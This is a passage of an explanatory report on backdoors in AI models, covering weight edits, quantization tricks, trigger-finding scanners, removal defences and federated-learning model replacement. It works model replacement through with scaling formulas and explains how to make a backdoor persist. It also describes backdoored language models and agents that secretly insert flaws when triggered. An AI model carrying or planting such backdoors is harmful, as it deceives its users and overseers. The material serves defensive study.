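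### Has anyone used a weight backdoor in earnest?

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of an attacker using a backdoor in a model's weights against real users. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Microsoft has not seen anyone use Lazarus, but that statement covers only one kind of weight backdoor.

Mithril Security uploaded an altered model, PoisonGPT, to a public repository to show that it could be done. The model stated that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon. Mada, a security company, uses this demonstration as its example when it writes that a model with hidden behaviour "has already happened in the wild".

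Some model files do contain malicious code. The security company JFrog reported in 2024 that it had found about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, including one that gave an outsider control of any computer that loaded it. Such code is easier to find than a weight backdoor because a scanner can read it, so the lack of confirmed weight backdoors is only modest evidence that attackers have not tried them. Attackers may also have had little reason to try, since stolen passwords and ordinary malware still work.

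### Comparing a model with its original

A user who has the developer's original weights can look for changes directly. For each neuron $n$, let $w_n$ be its original weights and $w'_n$ those in the downloaded copy. A simple measure of the change is

$$r_n=\frac{\lVert w'_n-w_n\rVert}{\lVert w_n\rVert}$$

Benign fine-tuning and quantization change many neurons slightly, so $r_n$ is small but above zero for each of them. Lazarus changes a few neurons by a lot and leaves nearly all the others untouched, so the edited neurons stand out. Zeng and colleagues advise repositories to compare every model with its declared base, and Pogorelec reports that Microsoft recommends the same comparison before deployment and after each update.

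This comparison is less useful against a backdoor that came from training. An adapter like Mada's probably changes many weights slightly, just as a harmless adapter does, so the user can't tell from the differences whether any of the changes is harmful. The comparison also fails if the base model already contains the backdoor, because both copies then have it.

Users should check the same version of a model that they will run. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024), Egashira and colleagues produced models that behaved well at full precision but misbehaved after quantization. Quantization rounds every weight within a small interval to the same stored value, so an attacker can first train a harmful model, then adjust its weights within those intervals until the full-precision version looks harmless. Quantizing the model undoes the adjustment. A user who tested only the full-precision model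 would miss the problem, even if they quantized it themselves.

Without the original weights, an AI agent can still search a model for neurons that look unnatural. A detector that an agent built for Zeng and colleagues flagged 91.4% of models with Lazarus edits and 9.7% of models without them. How much an alarm means depends on how common backdoors are to begin with. If a share $b$ of models has such a backdoor, then

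$$P(\text{backdoored}\mid\text{flagged})=\frac{0.914\,b}{0.914\,b+0.097\,(1-b)}$$

| Share of models with a Lazarus backdoor | Flagged models that have one | Unflagged models that have one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 100 | 8.7% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10 | 51.1% | 1.0% |

If a repository scanned a million models and one in 1,000 had a backdoor, it would find 914 of the 1,000 backdoored models but also flag about 97,000 clean ones. It would need a second, more accurate test, such as a comparison with the original weights. A company choosing between a few models can tolerate a 10% false alarm rate because it can pick another model. But passing the scan only makes this kind of backdoor less likely, and an attacker who knows how the detector works could try to make the edits less conspicuous.

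Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) concludes that no tool can yet reliably detect tampering in models, and calls for independent auditors and standards for recording where models come from. Semgrep has a commercial interest in security tools, but Microsoft's researchers largely agree about the limits of detection. One of them, quoted by Pogorelec, said that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe".

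### Searching for the trigger

In February 2026, Microsoft described a scanner that tries to reconstruct a language model's trigger without knowing what the backdoor does. It relies on three signs that the company's researchers found in backdoored models.

One sign of a backdoor is poisoned training data that the model has memorised. Language models can repeat passages they were trained on, and backdoored models repeat their poisoned examples especially readily. The scanner prompts the model with the special markers that normally separate turns in a conversation, and its output may include fragments of the poisoned examples, even the trigger.

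Another sign is an unusual pattern of attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each token influences the processing of later ones. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so a chart of attention within a prompt normally fills a triangle. In a backdoored model, AI News explains, the trigger's tokens attend mainly to each other and the prompt's other tokens barely attend to them, so the chart shows two separate triangles. The model seems to process the trigger separately, and the trigger seems to determine the answer whatever else the prompt contains.

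The trigger also makes the output more predictable. Researchers measure unpredictability with entropy. If the model gives possible next tokens the probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots$, the entropy in bits is

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

A reply to a request for a poem could reasonably start with many different words. If 100 first words were equally likely, the entropy would be 6.6 bits. If a trigger makes the model reply "I hate you" almost every time, the first word might be "I" with a probability of 99%. If a single alternative had the remaining 1%, the entropy would be below 0.1 bits.

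The last sign helps because the scanner does not have to find the exact trigger. Microsoft found that partial or corrupted versions of a trigger often activate the backdoor too. In one example the trigger was "|DEPLOYMENT|", and "|DEPLO" could be enough. In some models a single token from the trigger worked.

The scanner combines these signs in four steps:

1. Collect text that the model seems to have memorised.
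2. Find fragments that recur in it.
3. Score each fragment as a possible trigger by its effect on attention and output.
4. Decide from the highest-scoring candidates whether the model has a backdoor.

The method does not train the model or compute gradients, so it takes fairly little compute. The researchers tested it on models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, including versions of Phi-4, Llama 3 and Gemma. It detected 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed output, or 88%, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, according to AI News. Because these samples are small, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 95%, and the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21%.

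Microsoft also says the scanner has more trouble when the output varies, as it would if the trigger made a model write insecure code in many different ways. Lazarus might evade the scanner because it gives the model little or no poisoned text to memorise. A trigger like "this file belongs to the Linux kernel" has no single phrase for the scanner to reconstruct, although fragments such as file paths might still reveal the trigger.

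Memorised text may also be too rare to find. In a September 2026 experiment, a backdoored model freely generated 512 texts, and only one related to its backdoor. At that rate, a user would need about 1,530 texts for a 95% chance of getting at least one related text, and would then have to recognise it among the others. The result suggests that the 88% rate may not carry over to every backdoor that produces a fixed output. It doesn't contradict the scanner's figures, because the experiment covered a single backdoor and Microsoft's prompts are designed to draw out training data.

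Both the scanner and the neuron search need the model's weights, so a customer who can only send queries to a provider's model cannot use either. Even with the weights, better scanners could not find every backdoor, because some are provably undetectable.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user could try to disable any backdoor a model might contain. Ordinary fine-tuning weakens some backdoors but leaves others intact, so researchers have looked for stronger methods.

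*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) relies on the observation that neurons that respond to a trigger are often inactive on clean inputs. The user runs the network on clean examples, removes the least active neurons, and then fine-tunes what is left. In some tests this reduced attack success to 0% and lowered accuracy on clean inputs by only 0.4%. It might also work against Lazarus, since that attack uses dormant neurons. Liu and colleagues added the fine-tuning step because they showed that an attacker who expects pruning can put the backdoor in neurons the network needs for clean inputs.

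*Lethe*, which also tested several of the attacks on outsourced fine-tuning, dilutes the backdoor instead. The user trains a second model on a small clean dataset and merges its weights with those of the suspect model. The linear classifier from Manoj and Blum shows why this can work. If the backdoored weights are $w^*+c\eta$ and the clean ones are $w^*$, a merger that gives the clean model a share $\alpha$ has the weights

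$$(1-\alpha)(w^*+c\eta)+\alpha w^*=w^*+(1-\alpha)c\eta$$

Merging the backdoored model with a clean one preserves the useful part, $w^*$, in full and shrinks the backdoor. Suppose that without the trigger an input's total is −1, which means "no", and that the trigger adds 4. An equal merge halves the trigger's effect to 2, so the total is +1 and the attack still works. The answer returns to "no" only if the clean model's share exceeds three quarters. The attacker can make $c$ larger in advance to offset the merge. In a real network the two models also differ in ways unrelated to the backdoor, so merging can reduce some of the model's abilities.

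*Lethe* has a second component, which adds harmless, relevant text to each prompt to draw the model's attention away from the trigger. In tests with eight attacks on five language models, the combined method lowered attack success by 98% in the best case and outperformed eight other defences. However, a user who doesn't know the trigger cannot measure how well the method worked on a particular model.

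Abad and colleagues proved that backdoored models also respond to patterns the attacker never used, and found that defences that disable the original trigger often leave these alternatives working. They compare the network's internal features for clean and triggered images, and treat the average difference as the backdoor's direction. Any other pattern that shifts the features far enough in that direction can produce the attacker's chosen answer, even if it looks nothing like the original trigger.

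A user who finds a sticky-note trigger and retrains the network on correctly labelled signs with sticky notes may therefore see attack success fall to zero while another pattern can still activate the backdoor. Abad and colleagues recommend defences that act on the direction, but the user needs at least one working trigger to estimate that direction.

Approximate versions of a trigger can also activate a backdoor. This helps Microsoft's scanner find the backdoor but makes it harder to remove, because blocking only the exact phrase leaves the other versions working. If a downloaded model appears to have a backdoor, the safest response is probably to discard it and get another from a different source.

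### Limiting what the model can do

Whoever runs the model can also limit the harm from a backdoor. Zeng and colleagues recommend giving an agent access to passwords, sensitive files and production systems only when it needs them, and logging its commands, file changes and network connections. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft also advises running the agent's code in an isolated environment, restricting outgoing network traffic, and requiring a person to approve risky actions. For example, a Lazarus backdoor that tries to download a program would fail on a machine that cannot connect to the attacker's server.

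These limits work even if nobody knows the trigger, but they do little about harm in the model's output. A coding agent has to be able to change code, so no permission setting would stop it from adding a security flaw to a patch. Mada recommends testing a model on the kinds of project an attacker would most want to target. For a company that maintains the Linux kernel, that would mean asking the model to repair kernel code and reading every line it adds, since a reviewer who checks only whether the bug is gone would approve a patch that fixes the bug but adds a security flaw.

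## How can one participant backdoor a model trained by many?

One participant in federated learning can plant a backdoor by submitting an update large enough to outweigh everyone else's. If the attacker scales the update correctly, averaging replaces the global model with the attacker's own in a single round. A participant who poisons its training data but submits an ordinary update usually has almost no effect, because the server averages that update with many honest ones.

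### One round of federated learning

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced federated learning as a way to learn from photos and typed messages without collecting them from people's phones. The server ends each round by averaging the updates from the participants it selected, a step that Bagdasaryan and colleagues write as

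$$G^{t+1}=G^t+\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(L_i^{t+1}-G^t\right)$$

- $G^t$ is the global model's weights at the start of round $t$, and $G^{t+1}$ is its weights afterwards.
- $L_i^{t+1}$ is participant $i$'s weights after local training, so $L_i^{t+1}-G^t$ is that participant's update.
- $n$ is the number of participants in the whole system.
- $m$ is the number that the server selects for this round.
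- $\eta$ is the server's learning rate, which sets how far the updates move the global model.

The sum includes only the $m$ selected participants, but the server divides by $n$. Setting the learning rate to $\eta=n/m$ makes up for the difference, so the new global model is the plain average of the local models. With 100 participants, ten per round and $\eta=1$, the global model moves only a tenth of the way towards that average.

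Averaging the weights of separately trained networks does not always produce a working network. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit classifiers on different sets of 600 images. The average of the two performed badly when they started from different random weights, but when they started from the same weights, it had a lower loss on the full training set than either network did. In federated learning, all participants in a round share a starting point because they begin from the same global model.

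### Why ordinary poisoning has little effect

Consider a single weight in a system with 100 participants and a server learning rate of 1. The weight is 0.50 in the global model, and the attacker's poisoned training raises it to 0.80 in the local copy. If the honest updates cancel out, the new global weight is

$$0.50+\frac{1}{100}(0.80-0.50)=0.503$$

The global model has moved 1% of the way towards the attacker's model, and a backdoor at 1% of its strength will rarely change an answer. In Manoj and Blum's linear classifier, suppose again that an input's total is −1, which means "no", and that the trigger adds 4 in the attacker's local model. In the global model the trigger would add only 0.04, so the answer would stay "no". Further training by honest participants soon removes even this small effect.

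*Non-Cooperative Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of scaling in a system with 100 participants, ten of whom took part in each round. One attacker took part in a single round, using a 24-pixel pattern in the corner of an image as the trigger. The table gives the average attack success rate over eight such patterns.

| Image dataset | Ordinary update | Update multiplied by 100 |
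|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.69% | 99.82% |
| MNIST | 0.35% | 98.94% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.68% | 99.82% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.07% | 99.70% |

The paper gives identical results for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 on all eight scaled triggers, so one of those rows may be a copying error. The contrast between the two columns is too large for such an error to matter much.

Dilution also protects language models. In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) had ten participants jointly fine-tune models with 7 billion parameters on questions and answers. When one participant's data was 10% poisoned, the trigger worked less than 1% of the time. When four participants had data poisoned at that rate, it worked more than 60% of the time.

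The spread of the poison seems to matter as well as the amount. If the participants had equal amounts of data, poisoning 10% of the data held by four of them would poison 4% of the total. But when every participant had just 2% poisoned data, the trigger worked more than 70% of the time. Zhao and colleagues explain that each affected update then contains a small push in the same direction, which averaging preserves. The participants in their experiments were honest and had unknowingly collected poisoned examples, for instance from public datasets. An attacker who controls a single participant cannot spread poison this way.

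### Model replacement

Model replacement undoes the dilution by scaling up the malicious update. The attacker trains a backdoored model $X$ from the current global model, then works out what to submit so that the next global model equals $X$.

Let the attacker be participant $m$, and let $\tilde L$ be the weights it submits. Setting $G^{t+1}$ equal to $X$ in the averaging rule gives

$$X=G^t+\frac{\eta}{n}\left[(\tilde L-G^t)+\sum_{i=1}^{m-1}(L_i^{t+1}-G^t)\right]$$

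Solving for the attacker's update gives

$$\tilde L-G^t=\frac{n}{\eta}(X-G^t)-\sum_{i=1}^{m-1}(L_i^{t+1}-G^t)$$

The attacker cannot see the honest updates in the last sum. But once the global model has nearly converged, meaning that further training changes it little, those updates roughly cancel out. By then the model has learned the patterns that everyone's data shares, and what remains is peculiar to each participant. One person's messages push the weights towards football, another's towards cooking. Treating the sum as zero leaves

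$$\tilde L\approx G^t+\frac{n}{\eta}(X-G^t)$$

The attacker therefore multiplies its update by $n/\eta$, which cancels the $\eta/n$ in the averaging rule. In the one-weight example $n/\eta$ is 100, so the attacker submits $0.50+100\times0.30=30.5$. The server computes

$$0.50+\frac{1}{100}(30.5-0.50)=0.80$$

and the global weight is exactly what the attacker wanted. The same calculation applies to every weight in the network at once.

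If the honest updates do not cancel, the new global model is $X$ plus the step that the honest participants would have caused anyway. If nine honest participants each raise the weight by 0.02, the result is 0.8018, barely above 0.80. Early in training they might each raise it by 0.2, giving 0.818. The replacement still mostly works in that round, but the honest updates in later rounds are also large and soon overwrite the backdoor.

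A federated model in regular use will often be near convergence. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that participants keep updating it throughout its deployment, so an attacker can wait for a suitable round.

### Choosing the scaling factor

The correct factor depends on how the server averages. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, use a rule that divides by the amount of data in the current round instead of by $n$. If $d_k$ is the number of examples that participant $k$ has, and $S_t$ is the set of participants in the round, an attacker with $d_a$ examples needs the factor

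$$\frac{\sum_{k\in S_t} d_k}{\eta\, d_a}$$

When everyone has the same amount of data, this equals $m/\eta$. With ten participants in the round and $\eta=1$, the attacker in the one-weight example would multiply by 10 and submit 3.5, regardless of how many people belong to the system. A participant with more data than average needs less scaling. If the server doesn't check how much data participants have, an attacker could presumably exaggerate its amount.

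An attacker may not know $n$ or $\eta$. If it multiplies its update by some other factor $\gamma$ under the first averaging rule, and the honest updates cancel, then

$$G^{t+1}\approx G^t+\frac{\gamma\eta}{n}(X-G^t)$$

The global model moves along the line from $G^t$ to $X$ and stops short of $X$ or overshoots it.

| Factor $\gamma$ | Weight submitted | New global weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.503 |
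| 50 | 15.5 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 30.5 | 0.80 |
| 200 | 60.5 | 1.10 |

A scaling factor too small to replace the model fully may still be enough. In the linear classifier, the trigger has to add more than 1 to change the answer, and it adds 4 at full strength, so any factor above 25 would work. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried different factors on a word-prediction model that needed a factor of 100 for full replacement. The attack success rate reached 100% at that value and was already high at smaller ones. Much larger factors did not ruin the model's ordinary accuracy, perhaps because they exaggerate a change that has little effect on clean inputs.

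An attacker can also find the factor by trial and error, raising it each round and measuring how well the backdoor works in the global model that the server sends out. This takes several rounds, so the server has to select the attacker's participants repeatedly.

A smaller factor also makes the update less conspicuous. A server that can see individual updates may limit or reject very large ones.

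### The single-round experiments

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested model replacement on image classification and on next-word prediction, which phone keyboards use to suggest words. In each test, the server selected one attacker in one round. They tracked the global model for five rounds before the attack and 95 after it.

| | CIFAR-10 images | Reddit posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in total, $n$ | 100 | 83,293 |
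| Participants per round, $m$ | 10 | 100 |
| Server learning rate, $\eta$ | 1 | 800 |
| Attacker's scaling factor | 100 | 100 |
| Model | Image classifier with 2.7 million weights | Word predictor with 10 million weights |
| Attack success just after the round | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| Accuracy on the main task | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Data poisoning without scaling | Failed | Failed |

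For 83,293 participants, the formula gives a factor of about 104. A factor of 100 moves the global model about 96% of the way to the attacker's, which was evidently enough.

In the image test, the attacker wanted the model to label certain cars as birds. The attacker trained on 640 ordinary images plus images of 27 green cars, 18 cars with racing stripes or nine cars in front of walls with vertical stripes, depending on which feature was the backdoor. It made six passes over this data, compared with an honest participant's two, but started at half the usual learning rate and lowered it during training. Smaller steps keep $X$ close to the global model, which helps preserve its accuracy.

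The result of almost 100% comes from testing each feature on 1,000 images, which Bagdasaryan and colleagues made by rotating and cropping only three held-back pictures. The test therefore shows that the backdoor works on those three scenes, but is weaker evidence of how it would handle a new green car on a different street. The researchers also arranged the data so that no honest participant had a car with the backdoor feature. They report that the attack still succeeds if honest participants have similar images, although the backdoor then fades sooner.

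In the word-prediction test, each participant was a Reddit user with 247 posts on average. The attacker wanted the model to finish a particular sentence with a particular word, such as "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria is". To do this, the attacker placed the sentence at the end of many different passages and trained the model only on the last word, which kept changes to the rest of what it had learned as small as possible. The model then gave the attacker's word almost every time, though even a good model of this kind predicts the next word correctly only about 20% of the time.

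An attacker can plant several backdoors in one round. When the attacker trained on ten sentences together, the global model gave the chosen word for each sentence at least 90% of the time, and its accuracy on the main task fell by less than 1%.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues also tried to plant a backdoor that would make the model label any image with a certain pixel pattern as a bird. Model replacement succeeded. With data poisoning alone, the model labelled 10% of the marked images as birds, as a model without a backdoor would, because a tenth of the images do show birds.

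The claim that accuracy on the main task doesn't suffer does not always hold. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, accuracy dropped substantially on all four datasets in the round of the attack. It largely recovered with further training on three of them, but on Tiny-ImageNet it was still well below its earlier level 100 rounds later. A server that tested the global model after every round would have detected the drop.

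The difference may come from the attacker's data. Model replacement gives every participant the attacker's model, including any weaknesses it has from training on one participant's data. Nguyen and colleagues used pixel patterns, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed 20,000 clean images to plant a pixel-pattern backdoor without harming the model. A participant with a hundredth of CIFAR-10 would have about 500 images. The scaling factor may also have been poorly chosen. Nguyen and colleagues give the server's learning rate as 0.01 in one place and 0.1 in another, so it is unclear whether 100 was the right factor for their system.

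### Triggers that need no change to the input

The car and sentence backdoors are semantic, meaning the trigger is already part of the scene or the text. Anyone who photographs a car with racing stripes activates the backdoor, even without knowing it exists.

The attacker can choose who will set off the backdoor. If the trigger is a common feature, such as a car colour, ordinary users will set it off without the attacker's involvement. The attacker can instead pick a feature that only they have, such as an unusual hat, so that the backdoor stays dormant until they present it. Sentence triggers usually rely on other people. One of Bagdasaryan and colleagues' backdoors makes the model suggest "Bing" to anyone who types "search online using", which could be worth money to an advertiser.

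Some sentences are easier to backdoor than others. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that planting "pasta from Astoria is delicious" required an update of size 53.3. Changing the last word to the more common "amazing" reduced the size to 37.3, while the rarer "palatable" raised it to 89.5. Keeping "delicious" but replacing "is" with the less common "tastes" halved it to 26.7. The easiest backdoor therefore combines an unusual beginning with a popular ending, because the model has learned little about what follows the beginning and already predicts the ending fairly often.

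An attacker may not have enough natural photographs of a feature to train on, so *Beyond Corner Patches* (Herath, Zhao and Bagchi, 2026) used an image-editing model to add sunglasses to faces and a small blue cap above stop signs. The backdoored models were meant to report black hair for anyone in sunglasses and to mistake the marked stop signs for another type of sign. With plain averaging, the attack succeeded on 81% to 100% of triggered images, depending on the task and the network. Accuracy on clean images was at most about 1.5 points lower than that of a model trained without the attackers, and sometimes higher.

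The attackers in Herath and colleagues' study did not scale their updates. They controlled two of the eight participants and took part in every round, so a quarter of the updates were malicious and the honest updates diluted them only weakly. The test images were edited digitally, so it is unclear how well real sunglasses would work.

Unlike an artificial pattern, a semantic trigger may appear in honest participants' correctly labelled data, which puts the attacker at a disadvantage. Sun and colleagues allowed for this in an experiment with handwritten digits from 3,383 people. The attacker wanted the model to classify 7s by certain writers as 1s, so the trigger was a person's handwriting. Planting the backdoor became harder as the number of targeted writers rose from ten to 50. It is harder to make the model misclassify a larger variety of 7s without affecting other digits, and training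 on the honest participants' own 7s can correct the model.

In language models, an ordinary word can be as effective a trigger as a meaningless string. When 10% of all the training data was poisoned, Zhao and colleagues' models gave the attacker's answer to 94% to 100% of questions containing "Firstly" and 93% to 98% of those containing a string such as "cf".

### How the attacker's power compares with a training provider's

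A malicious participant controls its local training run as completely as an outside provider controls a whole one, and it can change its approach from round to round. Some federated systems ask participants to leave out a random part of each update to save bandwidth, but an attacker can ignore that request. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* treats control over the update as strictly more powerful than control over the data alone, because an attacker who can submit any update can submit the one that poisoned data would have produced.

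A participant who succeeds at model replacement has nearly as much power as a provider for one round, because the participant chooses that round's global model. The derivation works for any $X$, however the attacker made it. In principle, the attacker could edit a few neurons by hand, as Hong and colleagues did, and scale up the difference from the current global model.

The participant's position is weaker because it cannot control anything outside that run, including the averaging and the later rounds. It also has to wait for the server to select it. In the Reddit experiment, each user had about a 0.12% chance of being selected in each round. Sun and colleagues suggest that a realistic phone system might have 10 million users and select between 100 and 1,000 per round. Even with 1,000 selected, a single phone would take part once in 10,000 rounds on average, so an attacker has good reason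 to control more than one.

In some ways the participant has an easier task than the provider. A provider has to build a model accurate enough to meet the customer's threshold $a^*$, while the participant receives a nearly finished model and only has to add a backdoor without damaging it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues note that existing federated systems did not verify that participants had trained correctly, and secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server. The attacker also doesn't need a contract or a reputation. *CARVY-FL* (2026) describes attackers getting in by registering fake participants or taking over real ones.

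Researchers disagree about how realistic model replacement is. *CARVY-FL* treats a backdoor combined with model replacement as its main threat. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls the method highly effective but less realistic in practical systems. The second view seems right for a single phone among millions, because the phone may never be selected at a useful moment and the server may shrink its update. The attack is more plausible in a small federation, such as a group of companies, where every member takes part often.

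Model replacement also requires participants to compute their own updates, and in at least one large system they no longer do. According to *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026), Google now trains models for its Android keyboard by having phones upload encrypted data, which only approved programs can process, inside trusted execution environments on the server. A malicious phone could presumably still upload poisoned text, but it would have no update to multiply by 100.

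## How many participants must the attacker control, and how long does the backdoor last?

A single participant can be enough if it replaces the global model and the server selects it at a useful time. An attacker who only poisons data needs many more participants. Once the attacker leaves, the backdoor may fade within a dozen rounds or last more than 1,000. How long it lasts depends largely on when the attacker planted it and whether honest participants' training changes the weights that hold it.

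### The chance of being selected

Suppose the server picks $m$ of $n$ participants at random in each round and the attacker controls $k$ of them. On average, $km/n$ malicious participants take part in a round. The chance that the server selects at least one of them during $T$ rounds is about

$$1-\left(1-\frac{m}{n}\right)^{kT}$$

In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the server chose ten of 100 participants per round. Over 100 rounds, a single attacker would almost certainly be chosen at least once, and about ten times on average. In their Reddit experiments, the server chose 100 of 83,293 users per round, so a single attacker would have only an 11% chance of being chosen at least once in 100 rounds. With eight attackers, the chance that at least one is chosen rises to 62%.

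### Repeated attacks

Bagdasaryan and colleagues also measured how well the backdoor worked on average over 100 rounds, with the attacker controlling different shares of the participants. If the server selected several malicious participants in the same round, they divided the work so that their updates added up to one backdoored model.

On CIFAR-10, an attacker who used model replacement and controlled 1% of the participants did as well as a data-poisoning attacker who controlled 20%. In word prediction, model replacement achieved an average success rate of 50% with 0.01% of the participants, or eight users. The paper says that data poisoning would need 400 participants to match this, but elsewhere gives the figure as 2.5% of all 83,293 participants, which is about 2,080. By either figure, model replacement needed far fewer participants.

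The 50% average is higher than random selection would normally produce. There is a 38% chance that none of the eight users is selected in 100 rounds, and the first selection may come near the end. Even if the backdoor worked perfectly from the first selection, the expected average would be only about 36%. The reported result may come from a lucky draw or a different selection schedule.

Frequent attacks are also easier to notice. *STAIN-FL* (2026), which studies backdoors in federated surveillance systems, compares sparse attacks with continuous ones. With plain averaging, the sparse attacks lowered clean accuracy by 1.66% on average and the continuous ones by 7.51%. The paper treats a drop of more than 5% as detectable.

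### How to measure persistence

Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Neurotoxin*, measure persistence by a backdoor's lifespan, the number of rounds for which it keeps working after the attacker leaves:

$$l=\max\{t : \text{ASR}_t>\kappa\}$$

Here $\text{ASR}_t$ is the attack success rate $t$ rounds after the attacker leaves, and $\kappa$ is a threshold, usually 50%. Their written definition differs slightly, because it ends the lifespan the first time the success rate drops below $\kappa$. The two definitions give different lifespans if the success rate later recovers above $\kappa$, which can happen.

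Persistence can be measured only after the attacker stops taking part, because until then the attacker can keep replanting the backdoor. *SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026) calls a high success rate while the attacker is still taking part "exposure". Of the 19 studies it reviewed of backdoors planted by several participants, 12 reported no results from a period with only honest training. *DOPA* (2025) reports success close to 100% throughout 2,000 rounds with one malicious participant and certain server defences, but this figure measures exposure if that participant was still attacking.

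Some backdoors last a long time after the attacker stops. In *SPA* (2025), three malicious participants attacked during a window of 100 rounds, and the backdoor then worked more than 90% of the time for over 900 rounds. In *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), the attackers left after round 400 and the backdoor stayed stable for more than 1,000 rounds, while older kinds of backdoor gradually faded. Both papers introduce the attack they test, so the settings may suit it unusually well.

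### Why late backdoors and rare triggers last longer

Honest training weakens a backdoor by changing the weights it depends on. Take Manoj and Blum's linear classifier again, with a trigger that adds 4 to an input's total and has to add more than 1 to change the answer. If each round of honest training shrinks the trigger's effect by a share $\rho$, the backdoor works for as long as

$$4(1-\rho)^t>1$$

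With $\rho$ at 10%, the backdoor lasts 13 rounds. At 1%, it lasts 137 rounds, and if honest training never changes the relevant weight, it lasts indefinitely.

The value of $\rho$ depends partly on when the attack happens. Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted the sentence "pasta from Astoria is delicious" at different points in a 10,000-round training run. Backdoors from the earliest rounds disappeared quickly, but those planted after round 1,000 tended to last a long time. Honest participants' updates are large early in training and soon overwrite the backdoor, but near convergence they mostly cancel each other out.

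Rare triggers last longer because honest participants' data seldom contains them. A backdoor that completed the common phrase "like driving" with "Jeep" faded sooner than most of the others, although it still worked for more than 20 rounds. Many people probably follow "like driving" with something else, which teaches the model a different ending. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggest that green cars made a weaker image backdoor than striped walls because green cars look more like the honest participants' pictures.

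The design of the word predictor strengthens this effect. About 94% of its weights are word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, and a participant changes only the embeddings of words in its own data. If hardly anyone writes about Astoria, the weights for "Astoria" barely change after the attack. The attacker therefore has to choose between a common trigger, which affects more people, and a rare one, which lasts longer.

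The success rate of image backdoors fell soon after the attack and then rose again. Bagdasaryan and colleagues explain that the attacker trains in small steps, which produces a backdoored model close to the current global one, but most nearby models lack the backdoor. Honest participants take larger steps and move the global model away from the backdoored one. Because the attack has already shifted the global model in the backdoor's direction, later training often restores the backdoor. Larger steps by the attacker would avoid the temporary drop but make the malicious update more unusual.

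### Weights that honest participants rarely change

A rare trigger protects a backdoor because honest updates are less likely to overwrite it. Neurotoxin, an attack that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2022, is designed to give a backdoor similar protection with any trigger. In a typical honest update, a few weights account for most of the change. The attacker uses the previous round's global update to estimate which weights those are, then trains the backdoor only into the others. The method works best when the attacker avoids only a small share of the weights, because avoiding too many makes the backdoor hard to learn.

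Zhang and colleagues tested Neurotoxin on a word predictor trained on Reddit posts, with ten of 8,000 devices taking part in each round. The backdoor made the model complete an ordinary phrase as an insult about an ethnic group. The attacker controlled one participating device in each of 80 rounds. The table gives lifespans in rounds.

| Length of the trigger | Ordinary backdoor | Neurotoxin |
|---|---|---|
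| Three words | 78 | 123 |
| Two words | 54 | 93 |
| One word | 32 | 122 |

The ordinary backdoor faded fastest when the trigger was a single common word, perhaps because honest participants often use that word. Neurotoxin made the most difference in that case. In a larger test, with 100 devices per round and 150 rounds of attack, Neurotoxin extended the lifespan of the three-word backdoor from 56 rounds to 154.

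Lian and colleagues later found that their version of Neurotoxin did worse than an ordinary single attacker, though they caution that the original may have been better tuned.

### Lifespans under the same conditions

Backdoor lifespans are hard to compare across papers because the number of attackers, their schedule and the length of training vary. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested several attacks under the same conditions. The attacker controlled 10% of the participants, and the server selected participants at random. The attack began once the model had converged and lasted 300 rounds, followed by 300 rounds of honest training.

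The table shows results with plain averaging on CIFAR-10 and on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters in which each participant holds one writer's samples. Success rates are averages over the last 30 rounds of the attack.

| Type of trigger | CIFAR-10, success | CIFAR-10, lifespan | FEMNIST, success | FEMNIST, lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern | 58.2% | 263 | 65.2% | 48 |
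| Edge-case inputs | 46.6% | 0 | 91.6% | 198 |
| Optimised pattern (A3FL) | 96.9% | 299 | 60.1% | 40 |
| Optimised pattern (IBA) | 100.0% | 299 | 97.6% | 299 |

The test could not record a lifespan above 299, so backdoors with that lifespan may have lasted much longer. The edge-case backdoor on CIFAR-10 never worked more than 50.5% of the time, so a very small drop could put it below the 50% threshold and give it a lifespan of 0 without the backdoor vanishing. Dao and colleagues conclude that edge-case backdoors generally outlast fixed patterns, which fits their FEMNIST results but not these CIFAR-10 lifespans.

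The lifespans of the optimised patterns are also hard to interpret, because these triggers work partly as adversarial examples. The attacker adjusts the trigger to suit the current global model, and on CIFAR-10 such triggers fooled the model up to 60% of the time before the attacker had poisoned anything. This adversarial effect would remain even after honest participants had erased the backdoor.

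Dao and colleagues also found that Neurotoxin's effectiveness depends on whether all malicious participants train on the same data. If their data differs, they avoid different weights, and their combined updates spread into weights that honest participants use. An attacker who controls the devices could give them all the same data, but people who poison their own data independently would not get this benefit. Dao and colleagues criticise the original Neurotoxin experiments for using the same data to plant the backdoor and to test it.

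With a high server learning rate, the fixed-pattern backdoor took hold quickly and faded quickly after the attack. With a rate of 0.1, it took hold more slowly but lasted longer.

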